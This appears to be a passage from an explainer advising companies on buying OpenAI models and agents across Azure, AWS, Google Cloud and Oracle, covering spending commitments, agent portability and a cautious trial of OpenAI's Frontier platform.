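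A company that mainly uses Azure has little reason to change. It can already get OpenAI's models there, and according to The Next Web, Azure has the deepest connection to Microsoft 365, the office software that many such companies use. Opening an AWS account just to call GPT-6 Astra would mean a second set of permissions and logs for the same model. Frontier is the one product for which AWS might eventually matter, but the company can also ask OpenAI for it. Microsoft's Agent 365 is also worth considering because OpenAI plans to bring specialist dots to it, which may let an Azure customer manage some of OpenAI's agents with Microsoft's tools.

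A company that uses several clouds has more to gain from shopping around, because OpenAI now sells through AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle as well as Azure. It is sensible to run each agent where its data already is. The company can buy products that aren't tied to particular data, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, through the provider with which it has the largest unused spending commitment. If it is going to fall $2 million short of its commitment to AWS and $300,000 short of its commitment to Oracle, it should make a $1.5 million purchase through AWS, provided that AWS counts the purchase toward the commitment.

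Such a company should also keep its prompts, agent instructions, test cases and approval rules in its own files, outside any cloud company's agent service, so that it can move an agent without reconstructing what the agent was supposed to do. It should be slower than the other two to adopt Frontier, because adopting it would give one AI developer's platform a central place in a system the company has deliberately spread across suppliers. A trial with a few agents, including at least one that doesn't use an OpenAI model, would show whether Frontier works across all of them.
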